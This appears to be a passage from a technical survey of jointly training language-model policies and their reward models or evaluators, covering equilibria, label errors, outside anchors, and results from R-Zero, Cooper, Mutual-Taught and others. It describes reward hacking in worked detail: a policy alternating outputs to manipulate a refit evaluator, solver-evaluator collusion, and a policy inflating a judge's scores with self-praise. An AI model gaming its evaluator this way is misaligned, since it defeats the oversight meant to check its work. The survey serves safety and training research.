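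In a real loop, however, the reward model that scores the policy has usually been trained on the previous round's outputs. Suppose the solver in the example faces such an evaluator and plans over many rounds, with outputs limited to between 0 and 4. If it stays at 1.82, it earns 3.64 per round after effort. It earns more by alternating between 0.1 and 4. Refitting the evaluator on an output of 0.1 sets its slope to 3.9, so an output of 4 in the next round scores 15.6 and earns 14.0 after effort. Refitting on that 4 lowers the slope to 0, so the next output of 0.1 earns almost nothing, but refitting on the 0.1 restores the slope to 3.9. The solver averages 7.0 per round, nearly twice what it earns by staying at 1.82, while the average true utility falls from 3.97 to about 0.2.

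Every label in this example is accurate. The solver gains because it can act before the evaluator is updated. If the evaluator is refit to the outputs of both rounds together, its slope is only about 0.002 and the manipulation stops working. Keeping old data therefore protects against this kind of manipulation, even when the evaluator is too simple to represent the true utility.

Inaccurate labels create a different problem, which refitting the evaluator promptly doesn't solve. Suppose people mistakenly give every output of 5 or more a label of 10. A solver that anticipates refitting and searches the whole range will choose y = 5, where it earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 but the true utility is −5. If it took small steps instead, it would stay near 1.82, and a myopic solver taking small steps would stay near 3.33. Neither would reach the mislabeled outputs, so in this case wide search is as dangerous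 as anticipation.

The effective reward is ambiguous in the same way. Gauthier and colleagues note that an output gets a bonus if training the reward model on it pushes the model towards overestimating it. If the labels are accurate and the reward model refits fully, the policy has little opportunity to earn this bonus by deception. If people make predictable labelling errors, the bonus goes to outputs that attract those errors. The argument that a policy that anticipates retraining corrects itself therefore holds when the reward model refits fully before scoring the policy, trains on the kinds of output it will score, and receives accurate labels. If any of these conditions fails, the policy may gain more from manipulating the reward model than from improving its outputs.

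Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. The method trains several learners in parallel and rotates them through copies of the environment, so that a learner's changes to one copy mostly benefit whichever learner arrives next. In most settings of the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training, but it failed in the news recommender. In RLHF, context swapping would mean rotating several policies among several reward models. This would reduce the reward for manipulation, but also for the self-correction that Gauthier and colleagues want to restore.

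### Reweighting old labels

Collecting new human labels every round is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) refits the reward model to the current policy using only the original labels. Refitting helps because a reward model trained on the starting policy's outputs learns the best fit for those outputs. If the model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the current policy's outputs is generally different, and even unlimited data from the starting policy would not remove the difference.

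Their method multiplies the loss on each old comparison by an importance weight, which measures how much more likely the current policy is to produce the same pair of answers:

w = (π_now(a) π_now(b)) / (π_start(a) π_start(b)).

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to produce each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison counts four times. With this weighting, the reward model's loss on the current policy's outputs approaches the lowest it can reach as the number of comparisons grows.

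Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous for language models. If two answers have 100 tokens each and the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000, so a few comparisons could dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 shrinks them (a power of ½ would turn 17,000 into about 130) but brings back some of the original bias. Exact correction would also require a new reward model after every policy update, so in practice Ackermann and colleagues retrain it only after a set number of updates. Their method outperformed standard RLHF, DPO and related methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

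Importance weighting improves the follower's response, but the leader's update still doesn't account for that response. In the worked example, it would at best give the evaluator the correct slope at the solver's current output. The myopic solver already has that slope when it settles at 3.33. The method therefore corrects outdated evaluators, and a developer could combine it with FPO. Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that their corrected loop reaches the best policy.

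### Preparing for wrong labels

Neither importance weighting nor FPO helps if the labels are wrong. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) point out that the feedback loop can make label errors worse, because a policy that benefits from an error produces more of the outputs that trigger it. They assume that each recorded preference probability may be wrong by up to ρ in either direction and train the policy against the worst case. They build on SAIL, which, like DPO, writes the reward model's loss directly in terms of the policy.

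The worst case turns out to have a simple form. Let h be the difference between two answers in how far the policy has raised their log-probabilities above the reference model's. The worst possible labels add

ρβ × (average of |h|)

to the loss, where β is now the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy therefore pays for every strong preference it forms. For a fixed pair of answers, if people prefer the first 70% of the time and ρ is 0.1, the policy fits a preference of 60%. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the policy treats the answers as equally good relative to the reference model, because the preference could be an error.

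SGPO (Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization), the method in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, makes the policy cautious in the same way by training it against a follower, the worst-case distribution of preferences. In iterative RLHF, the reward model is trained to match human judgments, so a policy that predicts the reward model's reaction can anticipate where scores will change. SGPO's adversarial follower makes the policy cautious without predicting how the next round of labels will change the reward model. In a zero-sum version of the game, the steering term also disappears once the follower has responded, so the policy gains nothing by shifting the follower's response. The protection depends on how large an error the designer allows for. In the example where people label an output 10 when its true utility is −5, allowing for only small errors would not keep a solver that searches widely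 away from that output.

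## If training settles, is the end point a good one?

A stable end point can be a bad one, because convergence theorems apply to the objectives as written, whether or not those objectives are good. If a developer reversed every human label before training a reward model, the model's loss would be just as smooth and convex, so the same theorems would guarantee convergence towards the answers people like least. Even with accurate labels, training can settle at a bad end point if the solver and evaluator share an objective, if the solver never produces the answers that the evaluator misjudges, or if training starts near the wrong one of several equilibria.

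### When both parts gain from high scores

Suppose the evaluator approves or rejects each answer, and both the solver and the evaluator earn a reward for every approval. The evaluator does best by approving everything, and the solver then earns the full reward whatever it produces. Neither can earn more, so this collusive outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads. Training reaches it easily because players that share an objective form a potential game.

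A solver and its evaluator can share an objective without harm when something outside the pair determines it. In Bi-NAC, for example, the shared objective comes from an automatic checker that neither the actor nor the critic can change.

An evaluator that partly shares the solver's goal of high scores can remove the solver's reason to improve past a certain point. Suppose an answer's true worth u and its score s both lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator minimises (s − u)² − cs, where c is the weight on giving high scores. The evaluator then gives a score of u + c/2, capped at 1. With c = 1, every answer worth 0.5 or more scores 1, so the solver has no reason to improve beyond 0.5. With c = 2, every answer scores 1.

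### Errors that no data corrects

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied games in which every player responds optimally to its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. The beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

Suppose the solver can give answer A, worth 1, or answer B, worth 2. The evaluator correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 0, so the solver gives only A. Every new label is therefore for A, which the evaluator already scores correctly, so retraining changes nothing and the solver keeps giving an answer worth half as much as B. A solver that anticipates retraining also gets stuck, because without a label for B it can't predict that switching to B would raise B's score to 2.

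If the evaluator instead scored B at 3, the solver would switch to B, people would label it, and the next evaluator would score it at 2. If B were worth only 0.5, the label would lower its score and the solver would return to A. Labelling therefore corrects overestimates that lead the solver to switch. When the evaluator stores a separate score for each answer, the harmful errors that survive are underestimates, because the solver avoids those answers and people don't label them. An evaluator that generalises between answers can also keep producing new overestimates, as in the collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe.

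A solver that tries B 5% of the time eventually switches to giving B most of the time. The chance that it never gives B in 100 answers is about 0.6%. If the evaluator refits fully, one label raises B's score to 2. If each label closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, B's score passes 1 after seven labels, or about 140 answers. The solver then gives B 95% of the time and A 5% of the time, so its answers are worth 1.95 on average. If B had been worth 0, the trials would have lowered the average value of an answer by 0.05.

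An entropy bonus produces such trials automatically. With scores of 1 and 0, the solver gives B 5% of the time at an entropy weight of 0.34, but only once in about 22,000 answers at a weight of 0.1. A language model has far too many possible answers to try them all, so exploration helps only if the evaluator can generalise from the ones the solver tries.

### When the starting point picks the equilibrium

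Suppose an evaluator scores an answer of quality q as wq, where q lies between 0 and 1 and w lies between −1 and 1. The evaluator has no labels, so it is trained to maximise w², the squared gap between its scores for the best and worst answers. The solver maximises wq, so it produces the best answer at w = 1 and the worst at w = −1. Both outcomes are stable. Gradient training pushes w away from 0, so an evaluator that starts at w = 0.01 ends at the good equilibrium and one that starts at w = −0.01 ends at the bad one.

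*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) identifies this problem in a real system. A language model reads several answers from the current policy and writes yes-or-no rubric items to tell them apart, and a frozen verifier model applies the items. The new answers have no labels, so part of the rubric writer's reward is p(1 − p) for each item, where p is the share of answers that pass. An item earns 0.19 whether three out of four answers pass or only one does. Reversing every verdict would therefore reverse the ranking of the answers without changing this reward.

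DynamicRubric adds a second reward for correctly ordering a fixed set of ranked answers. Adding λw to the evaluator's objective in the small example serves the same purpose. With λ = 1, the bad equilibrium still exists, but only evaluators that start below −0.5 reach it. When λ exceeds 2, the bad equilibrium disappears.

In practice, the starting model seems to determine the direction. Across six preference benchmarks, the rubric writer's average accuracy rose from 37.8% before training to 56.9% when trained without the ranked answers and 58.1% when trained with them. A pretrained model that tends to favour good answers corresponds to a positive w.

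Early in training, the verifier in *RL Tango* marked every answer incorrect, which the paper calls "trivial but locally stable" behaviour. The researchers trained the verifier alone for 40 steps before using it to guide the solver, so joint training started from a different point.

### What an outside anchor does

An outside anchor is a source of judgments that neither the solver nor the evaluator can change, such as human labels, automated tests, or a fixed validation objective. If the evaluator loses enough reward for disagreeing with the anchor, approving everything or reversing its verdicts is no longer its best strategy. The anchor must also cover B to correct the error about it. A fixed set that includes B does this, but labels for the solver's current answers do not.

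*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested where an anchor has to act. One language model wrote short Python programs and also predicted their output. Each prediction earned a reward either for matching the program's actual output or for agreeing with the rest of the model's 16 answers for that program. The agreement reward has a bad equilibrium in which all 16 answers are the same. Each answer then earns the maximum reward even if it is wrong, and learning stops because no answer scores higher than the others. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

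The starting model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. With the gate, accuracy reached 71% when the solver's reward came from execution and 67% when it came from agreement. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% in every training run. Even the execution reward failed, because the data filled up with programs whose output varied between executions. In a simpler programming language where outputs never vary, training without the gate stayed near its starting accuracy with the execution reward but still collapsed with the agreement reward.

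When the gate let through only 5% of the failed programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy held up until the gate let through far more of them, so a developer who watched only validation scores would have noticed the problem late.

Several other systems keep a fixed check inside the loop:

- *OASES* (2026) trains one model both to search for information and to evaluate its searches, using known answers to reward the evaluations.
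- *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses code execution to check the tasks and answers that a single model produces.
- *ARCO* (2026) trains the policy on final outcomes alone for the first few epochs, which gives the evaluator time to catch up before its scores take over.
- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a learned judge with a rule-based check, because the policy can raise the judge's scores by inserting praise for itself.

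Adding a second learned evaluator to judge the first raises the same question about the second. If the new evaluator learns from the old one's verdicts, the enlarged system can have the same bad equilibria. If it learns from human labels, those labels anchor the system, and the end point depends on how well the new evaluator generalises from them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model trained on its own judgments gained approval without gaining accuracy, and that using more or larger judges did not close the gap.

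### Mutual-Taught, update by update

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter policy and a reward model without new human labels. The policy trains on the reward model's rankings, the reward model trains on the policy's answers, and the policy then trains again. The reward model's update assumes that the policy's new answers are better than its old ones, and discards a pair only if the current reward model scores the old answer much higher. The only check on whether the new answers are better therefore comes from what the original reward model had already learned.

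The baseline, iterative DPO with a frozen reward model, used all three parts of the dataset for policy updates, while Mutual-Taught reserved one part for the reward model. The table gives percentage win rates on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures adjust for answer length.

| Policy | Mutual-Taught, AlpacaEval 2 | Frozen reward model, AlpacaEval 2 | Mutual-Taught, Arena-Hard | Frozen reward model, Arena-Hard |
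|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23.1 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| After update 1 | 38.4 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 30.3 |
| After update 2 | 54.1 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| After update 3 | – | 47.2 | – | 34.7 |

Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 3.7 ahead on Arena-Hard. But it already led by 4.8 and 3.6 points after the first policy update, when both methods still used the original reward model, so its lead on Arena-Hard hardly grew after the reward model changed. Its checkpoint selection and higher learning rate may explain the early lead.

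Two other tests give better evidence that updating the reward model helps. When Shi and colleagues retrained the reward model only on comparisons labelled by the original one, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval. They also trained a different policy, Mistral-7B, for one iteration with each successive reward model. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one reward-model update and 46.8% after two.

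In a run with four smaller policy updates, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, but fell to 40.3% at the fourth update. At that point, the reward model still scored the new policy's answers higher than the previous policy's 57.7% of the time. The researchers' rule stops training when this figure drops below 60%, so it detected the decline, but a rule with a 50% threshold would not have.

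The paper's convergence theorem does not rule out such a decline. In the theorem, the policy and the reward model both raise the same quantity, the average score of ideal answers. Adding 10 to every score would raise that quantity without improving any answer. The loss actually used to train the reward model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of them would not change it. But this means the theorem describes a different objective from the one used in training.

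### Frozen and co-trained evaluators compared

*Cooper* reports the clearest collapse with a frozen evaluator. Its reward model compares each answer with a reference answer. In the co-trained version, a rule-based checker finds a correct answer among the policy's outputs, an assistant model turns it into a wrong one, and the reward model learns to tell the two apart. The checker is suited to finding correct answers because 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, although it accepts only 63% of all correct answers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

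| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports average scores of 54.93 for the starting Qwen model and 38.91 for the frozen reward model, but these do not match the five scores being averaged. When the reward model was frozen, the training reward rose to nearly 1.0 around step 120 as test accuracy fell. With co-training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7%.

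Co-training therefore prevented a large loss, but it scored only half a point higher than training with the rule-based checker and no learned evaluator. Co-training may help more where no rule can grade the answers, but *Cooper*'s method still needs a rule to choose its training examples.

In *RL Tango*, the verifier judges each step of a solution, and both models are trained using known final answers. The solver gets three updates for each verifier update. After 200 updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained on final answers alone. Joint training also did best in a smaller test, where the solver joined the last letters of words. In that test, the solver did worse with a frozen verifier than with none, but the frozen verifier judged steps inaccurately, so the result doesn't show how a good one would have done. During the main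 training runs, the weight on the verifier's rewards falls to 0.001, so by the end the solver is learning almost entirely from the known answers.

DynamicRubric provides a more direct comparison. After one round of training, it updated the policy again with either the old rubric writer or one retrained on the current policy's answers. The retrained writer produced larger gains on the generation benchmarks. Further training on the original policy's answers sometimes made the writer worse, so more training alone does not explain its improvement. The paper presents the method as a bilevel problem, but its evaluator responds to the previous policy, so the policy update does not account for the evaluator's reaction, as in other myopic training.

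*EvoLM* compares training the rubric writer jointly with the policy to training the writer first and then freezing it. Joint training produced the better policy, with an average score of 69.3%. This supports adapting the evaluator to the policy, although the frozen writer was also trained without one type of training pair, which requires answers from a changing policy.

### R-Zero and the loss of accurate labels

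*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside anchor. A challenger model writes mathematics questions, and a solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, so the evaluator is the solver's own majority vote. In each round, the challenger trains for five steps against a frozen solver, and the solver then trains for 15 steps on the new questions.

The next table gives results for a four-billion-parameter model that scored 42.6 before training. It also includes a version in which one model plays both roles. Another language model judged which labels were correct.

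| Round | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree, so training pushes it toward questions on which the majority vote is unreliable. Scores eventually fell at every model size tested, though later for larger models. Wrong labels do not fully explain when the decline began. The smallest model peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving in round three with 48.8% correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify the model's biases.

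Mishra (2026) argues in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* that the main problem is a narrowing range of questions. Mishra's method sorts existing mathematics problems into 128 groups and gives the question writer a bonus for covering neglected groups. The method scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of competition problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives the question writer human-written examples. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but biases the questions towards the topics people chose.

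### Credit for the gains, and evidence of convergence

Joint training usually adds updates as well as feedback between the solver and evaluator. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of extra training from that of its added objectives, because it has no baseline with the same number of updates. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives every method 500 policy updates and the same frozen judge. But its policy and rubric writer share weights, so training the rubric writer also changes the policy.

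In R-Zero's main comparison, the four-billion-parameter solver gained 7.4 points with a trained challenger and 2.4 points with an untrained baseline challenger. About a third of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the challenger.

None of these results establishes convergence. A benchmark score can stay level while the parameters drift or cycle, and it does not show whether either model could still improve against the other. A training schedule can also stop the parameters from moving before they converge. Mutual-Taught lowers the learning rate during each update and restarts the reward model from its original weights, so its successive models do not follow one continuous path. R-Zero's decline could be the start of a cycle, a move towards a bad equilibrium or continued drift, and four rounds are too few to tell which.
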